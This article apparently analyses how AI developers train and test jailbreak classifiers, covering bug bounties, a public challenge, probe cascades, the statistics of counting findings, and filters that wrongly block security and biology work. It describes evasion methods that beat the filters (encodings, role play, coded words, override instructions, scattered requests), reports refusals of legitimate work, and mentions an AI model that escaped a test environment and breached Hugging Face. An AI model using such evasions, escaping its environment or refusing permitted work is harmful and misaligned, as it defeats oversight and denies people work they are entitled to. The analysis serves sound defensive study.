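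Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. The researchers divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person was active, using a participant survey to set the block length. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and Anthropic's usual phrase, "over 3,000 hours", reflects the low end. The estimate could be too high, since people may exaggerate their hours in a survey. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour.

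The participants sent in 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unfiltered answer. Nobody got more than six fully detailed answers, even when their best answers from all their reports were combined. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. The choice of questions for such a test can therefore make a filter look much stronger or weaker.

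One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. Anthropic fixed the error and did not count the report against the classifiers. That is fair if the aim is to measure how well they classify, but a customer or an attacker would still have received the extra text. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure first among their lessons from running these systems.

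The bounty's main weakness as evidence is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is far too much for a product any company could sell. Refusing that much makes a filter much harder to get past, so the result showed that the method could resist skilled attackers, but not that a usable version would.

When the researchers replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts, the safety-trained model alone gave a passing answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

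They also tried to estimate how much the partial answers would help someone planning an attack. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, and a person completes each step with a probability of 95% given a full answer and 50% given half the detail. Without a filter, the chance of completing all 50 steps is about 8%. Based on their best tester's results, the researchers assumed that an attacker facing the filter would get a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, which reduces the chance of success to about two in a million. But the calculation treats a single failure as the end of the project, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people can ask again after a mistake.

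### A version that customers could use

For the revised version, Anthropic expanded the list of harmless subjects, used more transformations and reset the thresholds. It also built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the one behind the prototype. These classifiers cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

The new classifiers raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, compared with 44% for the prototype. Part of the improvement came from narrowing the task, since the prototype had also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the researchers applied the new methods to the prototype's rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. This was still a 25-fold reduction, so most of the improvement probably came from better training.

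The 0.38 figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says that the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers affected people who asked about chemistry more than the average user. On ordinary users' chemistry questions, the chatbot refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26%. Larger classifiers did better on such questions, which suggests that the small ones could not interpret the chemistry well enough.

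The new version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. The input classifier accounts for much of this because even a small classifier needs a lot of compute to read everything people send. In the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled, the average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system of this kind. From 3 to 10 February 2025, visitors to a website tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

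Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, which needed parts of the answer to the final question and substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two also got detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic decided that their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

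Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the 339 are the people who got past the first question, so the number who tried was probably higher. The four who answered all eight questions took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. After answering the first seven, each spent at least three more hours on the eighth.

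The challenge was easier for attackers than real use in some ways and possibly harder in others. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it says it can often adjust a deployed classifier within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak. But the classifiers it put into production were smaller than those in the challenge and had to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledges that this might make them easier to beat.

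The grader, a version of Claude with safety training, refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% for one question. Most affected participants submitted again. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result of 0.26% of all submissions. The company regraded the answers of two participants who had reached the last question but not passed it.

The winners had used encodings, role play, innocent words in place of dangerous ones, and instructions meant to override the system's own. None of these methods was new. But an encoding that works against an output classifier points to a specific design fault, because the classifier sees the coded answer without the message that explains the code.

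### Two weaknesses and one cure

Later testing confirmed that fault and found another. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past the paired classifiers. The attacker either scatters the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text and has the model put them together, or has the model disguise its answer. Four of the jailbreaks from this round drew at least half-detailed answers to all eight questions, after what the testers estimated was an average of 27 hours' work.

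Suppose a pupil gets the school's chatbot to use builders' terms for the ingredients of bread. The input classifier should block the attempt to set up this code, but misses it because the pupil has hidden it well. The output classifier then receives text that looks like advice on mixing mortar. Neither classifier has enough information to recognise the recipe, although anyone reading the whole exchange would recognise it at once.

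Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the user's message alone. As the chatbot writes its answer, the classifier scores the answer a few tokens at a time, together with the message. This also helps against requests scattered in pieces, because when the model reassembles the pieces, the result often resembles the codes that the classifier has learned to block. The change needed no new kind of training, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier when given the longer text.

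In human testing, the exchange classifier had less than half as many serious failures per attempt as the pair. But it needed about 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to check the answers.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to block them.

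The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. If the large one uses 3 units per exchange, running the small one on every exchange and the large one on a tenth of them uses an average of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the large one on everything. The small classifier then accounts for 77% of the compute, which is the share the researchers report.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. More of this saving came from replacing the large classifier with one built on a newer model and running it more efficiently, which cut compute by a factor of three, than from the two-stage design.

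No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the cascade to every question. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The bounty's results alone therefore give too favourable an impression of the cascade.

### Using the chatbot's internal activations

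By this stage most of the cost came from running the small classifier on every exchange. The next design replaced it with something that uses work the chatbot has already done. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

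$$p_t = \sigma(W \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here *a*ₜ is the set of activations at token *t*, *W* is the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for open models of a comparable design, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

A simple probe can be thrown off by a single odd token. To prevent this, the researchers averaged its raw score, *W* · *a*ₜ + *b*, over 16 consecutive tokens during training. They also changed the loss. Many harmful answers begin just like harmless ones, and the first generation's formula penalised a classifier for calling such an opening harmless if the answer later turned harmful. The new loss gives each position *t* its own weight *w*ₜ:

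$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t \, \mathrm{BCE}(y, \sigma(z_t)), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged score, negative where the probe classifies the text as harmless and positive where it classifies it as harmful. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The researchers set it to 1, so a position with a score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. The penalty is therefore very small when the probe classifies an innocent opening as harmless, but large when it confidently flags any part of a harmless answer. The large penalty is appropriate when one flag stops the whole answer.

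Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got through, and combining them worked best. Using activations from every layer (each successive stage of the chatbot's processing) also helped. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in a test on roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

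Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights using the same exchanges they used to measure performance, which usually makes a system look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, since equal weights did nearly as well.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment in December 2025. The table compares this system with the earlier designs.

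| Design | Computation, compared with the first | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The programme's clearest engineering success is the fall in the classifier's cost. According to Anthropic, the last design would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

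Anthropic describes the final design's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but the comparison is with the 0.38-point increase in refusals measured in early 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the first design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, which would make the drop about a third. The two designs in between refused less than the final one. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the researchers define it as a share of all queries, which would include some real attacks. The share wrongly blocked should therefore be somewhat lower.

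No participant in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing found a universal jailbreak for this system. Within months, outside researchers had an automated attack that Zhu and colleagues later found very effective against Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Anthropic reproduced the attack and found in a preliminary analysis that probes may resist it better than text classifiers, and that training on its output may help detect new examples.

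### Where human attempts enter

Most of the classifiers' training text is synthetic, even though people spent many hours attacking these systems. Human attempts contributed in other ways, which are easy to confuse because companies tend to describe all of them as learning from red-teaming.

The human testers' most important contribution was ideas. Once they had shown that a technique worked, researchers could turn it into a transformation and apply it to thousands of machine-written examples, or describe it to the model that generated attacks. Human attempts also led to the exchange classifier, by showing that the question and the answer needed to be classified together. More training examples would not have solved this problem, because the output classifier did not receive the question.

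Some attempts apparently also went into training directly. To test the probe, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from red-teamers "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training", which implies that they trained on other red-teamers' exchanges. They do not report how many, or how much difference it made, so other developers cannot learn from Anthropic's published work how useful a thousand human attempts are as training data.

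Human jailbreak attempts were used most visibly in testing, both in the bounties and in the probe test. Attempts from internal red-teaming also helped to set the cascade's first threshold, which the researchers placed low enough to flag the great majority of them. Attempts used this way affect the filter without entering the training set, so a strictly independent test would have to exclude them as well as the training data.

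A company with a small budget could build a first version of a classifier without human attackers, using a constitution and a language model to produce the training set. But Anthropic's first version had the same fault that the public challenge exposed, and its automated tests had not prevented it.

### The classifiers on Fable 5

Anthropic extended the approach to cybersecurity and most of biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It also began notifying users when a request was blocked and sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At first that model was Claude Opus 4.8, but by August blocked biology requests went to Opus 5.

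This makes a false alarm less serious, and Anthropic responded by blocking more requests. Its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories and are meant to block the two most dangerous, which cover activities such as writing malware and breaking into systems. Anthropic says they also block many requests in the third category, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a "safety margin", and some in the fourth, which covers ordinary work such as debugging. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

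The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported that June fell inside this margin. Anthropic says it unlocked only routine defensive work that the classifier had been blocking out of caution. The company still trained a new classifier to stop it, the most direct published example of one outside attempt leading to a new version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the new classifier may still let some information through in a very small fraction of cases, though Anthropic says this would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

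Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would annoy legitimate users. To let more of these questions through, it spent several weeks rewriting the biology constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, generating new training data from the revised rules and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in testing. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

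The 85% figure includes some requests that get through because the classifier now separates harmless questions from dangerous ones more accurately, and others that get through because Anthropic decided to allow more. The company says it verified that the new version still "generally" catches harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, but it gives no figure for that or for how well the new version resists jailbreaks.

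## Testing whether the filter has improved

After retraining a filter, a company needs to know whether the new version stops more attacks than the old one at about the same rate of false alarms. Outsiders often see only a claim such as "no universal jailbreak was found". To judge it, they need to know how the company defined a universal jailbreak and how hard people looked for one.

### What counts as universal

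Cunningham and colleagues use the usual definition of a universal jailbreak, one that works on most of the questions, but their headline result counts only jailbreaks that got answers to all eight. Testers of the final design found a jailbreak that got answers to six or seven of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unfiltered answer. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "high-risk vulnerability", but it arguably meets their definition of a universal jailbreak.

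The required level of detail also varies. No jailbreak got the final design to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of a full answer. For the two-stage cascade that preceded it, no jailbreak in the bounty got fully detailed answers to all eight, but external experts did find universal jailbreaks for that version outside the bounty.

The blogger Simon Willison raised a related objection to Anthropic's 2024 bounty. He was disappointed that the company had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. A company can meet this objection by publishing how many questions each jailbreak worked on, as Sharma and colleagues did for that bounty. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic also treats universality as a matter of degree.

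The company also usually decides whether a reported jailbreak counts. For instance, Anthropic maintained that the alleged bypass of Fable 5 was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A count of zero can therefore mean that nobody bypassed the filter, or that the company classified the reported bypasses as something else.

### A bounty without a winner

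None of the 113 reports in the 2024 bounty answered all ten questions. A common way to interpret zero successes is the rule of three. Suppose each report independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding. The largest *p* that would still produce zero successes in *n* reports at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

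If none of the 113 reports beats the filter, the upper limit on the success rate is about 2.7%. Without the 28 that Sharma and colleagues set aside, the limit is about 3.5%, so zero successes among the remaining 85 can't rule out a success rate of one in 30.

Even that limit depends on treating the reports as independent trials, which they are not. One person could send in several reports based on the same idea, so ten failures might be closer to one. For most of the programme, testers could also resubmit after learning which answers had passed, so the second try depended on the first. Testers also chose what to report, so the 113 reports leave out the attempts they abandoned.

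Counting people is somewhat better. With 183 active testers and no winner, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the share of testers who could beat the filter. At that rate, 1,000 similar people would include about 16 who could beat it. However, testers differ greatly in skill, and an attacker with unusual expertise may not resemble anyone in the sample.

A test's result can depend heavily on when the test ends. In the public challenge of February 2025, all four successes came in the last two days, so if Anthropic had closed it two days early, it could have truthfully announced that nobody had won. The four who succeeded were about 1.2% of the 339 participants, which is within the limit from the earlier bounty, although the filters and questions were different.

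### Counting serious findings

A yes-or-no result discards most of the information from a test. Cunningham and colleagues instead compared their four designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as jailbreaks that answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unfiltered answer. They divided this count by the number of messages testers sent, because some systems received much more testing than others.

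The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, gives the range of true rates that fit each count reasonably well (a 95% confidence interval). The calculation assumes that findings are independent rare events.

| System | Serious findings | Queries | Findings per thousand queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
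| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The measured rate fell by about half from the first system to the second, and by nearly three-quarters from the first to the fourth. But the ranges overlap heavily. Because the fourth system had only one finding, its true rate could be higher than the rate measured for the first.

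To test whether chance could explain the difference, suppose that the first two systems were equally strong. Together they had 15 findings in 921,000 queries, and the second system received 24.5% of those queries. Each finding would then have a 24.5% chance of falling on the second system. The probability that at most two of the 15 would do so is the sum of the probabilities of zero, one and two:

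$$0.755^{15} + 15(0.245)(0.755)^{14} + 105(0.245)^2(0.755)^{13}$$
$$\approx 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249$$

There are 105 ways to choose two findings out of 15. Two equally strong filters would produce a split at least this favourable to the second about one time in four.

The first and fourth systems had 14 findings in 893,000 queries, and the fourth received 22.2% of the queries. The probability that at most one finding would fall on the fourth is

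$$0.778^{14} + 14(0.222)(0.778)^{13} \approx 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149$$

That is about one in seven. Researchers conventionally look for a probability below one in 20 before they rule out chance, so neither comparison is convincing by itself. The filters may still have differed in strength, but the counts are too small to tell.

The three later systems together had eight findings in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the later three would occur by chance about one time in 22. This is better evidence that Anthropic improved on its first design, but it is weaker than it looks because the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

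Repeated ideas could weaken the evidence further. If the 13 findings on the first system were variants of five methods, counting each method once would leave five findings on the first system and one on the fourth. Chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 60% of the time.

The same calculation applies to the claim about universal jailbreaks. Testers found four that got the first system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail, and none that did so on the fourth. If the two systems were equally strong, there would be about a 37% chance (0.778⁴) of finding all four on the first. The lack of universal jailbreaks on the fourth system is therefore only slight evidence that it was harder to beat.

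More testing would help. If testers had sent the fourth system 695,000 queries, as many as the first received, and made four serious findings, the rate would be close to the one measured. But such a split would occur by chance only about one time in 40.

Anthropic's more recent claim about Claude Fable 5 rests on even less testing. In June 2026, SC Media reported that a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work had found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal ones. By the rule of three, the true rate of universal jailbreaks could be as high as 0.03 per thousand attempts. That is about five times the rate at which testers found jailbreaks that answered all eight questions on the oldest system in the table. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed, but it suggests that 100,000 attempts are too few to show an improvement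 over that system.

### What a query measures

Dividing by the number of queries treats every message as equal effort. On the fourth system, testers sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 30 seconds. Many must have been quick variations or automated messages. A tester who sends 50 versions of a failed prompt makes the filter look stronger than one who thinks for an hour and sends a single message.

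Cunningham and colleagues counted a tester's queries only if the classifiers refused more than 5% of them, to exclude people who might be using the programme for something other than red-teaming. But this rule means that the filter being tested affects whose queries count. Suppose a tester sends 9,000 queries for ordinary office work and 1,000 attacks. If the filter blocks 600 of the attacks, the refusal rate is 6% and all 10,000 queries count, including the office work. If a weaker filter blocks 450, the rate is 4.5% and none count. The rule could also exclude the queries of a skilled attacker who seldom triggers the filter.

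Anthropic changed other conditions after testing the first two systems:

- It introduced the new questions and sample rubrics described earlier. The questions could move the rate in either direction, while the rubrics should have helped testers write better attacks.
- It raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and lowered it for narrower ones. Testers had more reason to look for complete jailbreaks but less reason to report one that answered six questions.
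- It replaced limited credits with free access through a special version of the model. Free messages encourage people to send more of them for each idea, which lowers the rate of findings per query. Anthropic also meant the change to prevent misuse, which would raise the rate by removing harmless queries from the count.

The systems also protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference mattered little for the first two systems, because earlier work had shown that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers.

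The fairest comparisons are therefore between the first and second systems and between the third and fourth, since each pair had similar rules. If the third and fourth systems were equally hard to beat, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to the newer one about half the time. The counts are therefore almost no evidence that adding the probe made the filter harder to beat, although it did make the filter far cheaper to run.

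### Hours to a finding

Another measure is how long successful testers needed. The only jailbreak that got all eight questions answered on the system with the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four found on the first system. Serious findings took an average of 33 hours on the cascade, and the only one on the final design took 30 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours was the highest minimum discovery time for any of the systems. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a system with 13 findings has more chances of a quick one than a system with only one finding. It also means that the exchange classifier's other serious finding took less than 30 hours, so one tester needed more than three times as long as another on the same system.

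These times exclude the testers who failed. On the final design, the successful tester spent 30 hours, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736. An attacker who has the right idea might need about 30 hours, but a company that wants to pay for one more finding should probably budget for closer to the total.

The testers also estimated the time to each finding themselves. Anthropic's estimates of total effort are uncertain too. Its estimate for the 2024 bounty relied on a survey that 69 people answered, and the top of the range was more than twice the bottom. A comparison of total hours could therefore easily miss a real difference or suggest a false one.

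Having the same experts repeat a test over time can keep the testers' skill roughly constant. The UK AI Security Institute has done this with several companies' systems. According to the UK government, the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that for some models it rose from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months. The institute's red team, which Davies leads, has presumably become more skilled over time, so the safeguards may have improved by more than these figures suggest.

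The institute still broke every system it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, so a strong result in a biology bounty is poor evidence that a company's other filters work.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies and his team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. A tester needed 30 hours for Anthropic's final design, but the difference is weak evidence of which company had the better filter, because the subjects were different and the institute's team is highly skilled. In another test the article describes, the team used custom software to send thousands of automated prompts.

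### Attempts from people the filter has never met

New human testing is expensive, so developers also replay recorded attempts against each version of a filter. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes and classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts had never been used for training.

Separating people in this way stops a classifier from scoring well just by recognising one attacker's habits. It doesn't guarantee that the attacks in the test are new, since two people may have copied the same method from the same website.

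The best probe let through about 1.4% of these attacks, or roughly 100. This makes the rate much more precise than one based on a single serious finding, though less precise than if the 7,000 attacks had been independent. The researchers also set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so no classifier could score better just by blocking more.

This test did show a benefit from the probe: together, the probe and the small separate classifier stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did. This supports the fourth design where the counts from live testing are least informative. But the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if the user might already have seen harmful text, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate.

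Errors by the automatic judge can also distort such a comparison. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes. The reported success rate is then

$$\text{reported rate} = 0.90 \times \text{true rate} + 0.05 \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

If a new filter cuts the true rate from 10% to 1%, the reported rate falls from 13.5% to about 5.9%, so a tenfold reduction looks like little more than a twofold one.

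The judge may also make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge's errors lower the measured success rate for one system to an average of 46% and raise it for the other to 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking and publishing a judge's accuracy separately for each system.

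A comparison of the old and new filters also needs to give attackers the same number of tries against each. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. A company could similarly make its new filter look better by allowing attackers fewer tries than it did against the old one.

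### Why fixed tests age

A set of recorded attempts becomes less useful as a test each time a developer uses it. Even if the attempts never enter the training data, the developer keeps the changes that improve the score and drops the rest, so the filter gradually adapts to the set. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can have this effect, and they recommend regular testing by people as well.

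Attacks also change, so a detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month's jailbreaks missed a much larger share of jailbreaks nine months later. The researchers assumed that the attackers were unaware of the detector. A filter in a popular product would probably become outdated faster, because people adjust their attempts to get past it.

Testing with old jailbreak attempts favours a new filter, because people wrote them to beat an earlier version and nobody has yet designed attacks for the new one's weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers stopped more of the 2024 bounty's attempts than the version the testers had attacked, but cautioned that the result might not be representative for this reason. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks and a contest with over 500 participants to beat 12 published defences,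 most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

A fixed set still works as a regression test. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with one, along with new rounds of automated attacks, and concluded that the model was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview gives no success rates or counts for that claim, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

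Automated attackers can adapt to a new system and apply similar effort each time. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The software could continue for up to 400 turns and backtrack whenever a safeguard blocked it. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but Anthropic says most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so part of the improvement may have come from blocking a larger number of harmless requests.

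The last of Anthropic's four earlier designs refused less real traffic than the first, so the designs did not become stronger merely by blocking more. The second design could also read an answer together with the question, which was a good reason to expect it to do better than the first. Combined with the counts and the replayed attacks, this makes a real improvement likely. Its size remains uncertain, and Anthropic's figure of nearly four times fewer serious findings per query should not be taken literally.

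### Most blocks may be mistakes

A company might also try to judge its filter by the number of conversations it blocks. This works badly when attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, and its filter blocks 0.05% of them, the rate for Anthropic's final design. Assume that 100 of the exchanges are real attempts to get forbidden content and that the filter catches 95 of them:

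| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 4,905 | 9,994,995 | 9,999,900 |
| All exchanges | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks about one harmless exchange in 2,000, but only 95 of the 5,000 blocks, or about 2%, are correct. A company that claimed to have stopped 5,000 attacks would be overstating the number more than fiftyfold.

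The result depends heavily on the assumed number of attempts, which nobody outside the company is likely to know. If there were 1,000 real attempts and the filter caught 950 of them, 19% of the same 5,000 blocks would be correct. Catching 99 of the original 100 attempts instead of 95 would barely change the 2%, but halving the number of harmless exchanges blocked would nearly double it.

The logs also can't easily show how many attacks the filter misses. Staff could find the 95 caught attempts by reading all 5,000 blocked exchanges, but the five missed ones are among nearly 10 million others. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges that got through would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one. To estimate the share of attacks a filter catches, a company therefore needs attempts it already knows about, such as those from paid testers.

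## Wrongly blocked users and filters used for political censorship

If most of a filter's blocks are mistakes, many of the people who reword a blocked request have done nothing wrong. Their messages still look like evasion in the logs, so a company that trains on evasion attempts may train its filter to block them. The training methods also work regardless of what the filter forbids, so a government can use them to censor its critics.

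### Refused at work

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, refused a harmless request that April. Helton, who works in security, had asked it to find interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product the engineer controls. Claude Code found a fault that a one-line change would fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work.

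Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had the same problem during a real attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems in July, and staff tried to use a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, so the filters on commercial models blocked the requests. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and did in hours what would usually take days. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment.

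Filters refuse some requests by mistake and others as a matter of policy. Anthropic lists incident response, log analysis and debugging as harmless work that Fable 5's filter should allow. But Anthropic deliberately blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Better training data can correct the mistaken refusals, but penetration testers will stay blocked unless Anthropic changes its policy or checks who they are.

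Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* ("Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI you're not a villain"), reports that the same request can be answered in full one day and refused another. Security specialists therefore spend time searching for acceptable wording, even after a company has verified them.

Users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, have also objected to new content restrictions. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of angry posts, but the filter is only one possible cause. Many of the quoted complaints are about a new model, and the company had also added advertising, usage limits and age checks. The company had reasons to be stricter, since families of users who killed themselves are suing it. The article describes complaints but no attempts to get past the filter.

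### When a rewording looks like an attack

AI companies encourage blocked users to reword their requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a sample block notice that reads, "If this seems wrong, try rephrasing your request." The notice Helton received suggested editing the message or starting a new session. A user who follows this advice leaves the same record as an attacker, a block followed by a different version of the request.

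The earlier example of 5,000 blocks, of which 4,905 were mistakes, shows how badly this could distort a training set. If one in five of the wrongly blocked users rewords their message once, and the attacker behind each of the 95 real attempts rewords ten times, the result is 981 harmless rewordings and 950 hostile ones. A company that labelled every rewording as an attack would mislabel about half of them.

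Retraining on those labels would train the classifier to block ordinary descriptions of security work. The next version would block more of them, more people would reword their blocked messages, and the reworded messages would enter the next training set. Resetting the threshold would keep the overall false-positive rate steady, but only by blocking fewer people elsewhere, so security workers would still be worse off than before.

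None of the published evidence cited here shows that this loop has occurred at any company, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its account of its security filters how it labels rewordings. Anthropic has seen part of the mechanism, though. Its early classifiers blocked too many harmless messages when they were trained on machine-written attacks that had drifted away from the forbidden question.

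A human reviewer can remove the obvious mistakes, but no one could label some requests correctly from the text alone. Scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and Anthropic warns that people planning harm can disguise dangerous work as this kind of research. In cybersecurity, whether a test is lawful or criminal often depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner agreed.

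### Verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic now check who the user is. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has three levels. In OpenAI's example, the default GPT-5.5 refuses to write working attack code for a published software flaw, but a verified user gets the code. Running the code against a live server requires a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which comes with stronger checks. Because the same text is forbidden to one user and allowed to another, a company that trained one classifier on both users' conversations without recording their access level would give it contradictory examples.

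Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access introduced that October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, and individuals can apply for it with government-issued photo ID. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and is open only to organisations, which must provide evidence such as staff certifications or a record of past tests. Specialized Access is for testing systems like power grids, and Anthropic reviews requests for it with the US government.

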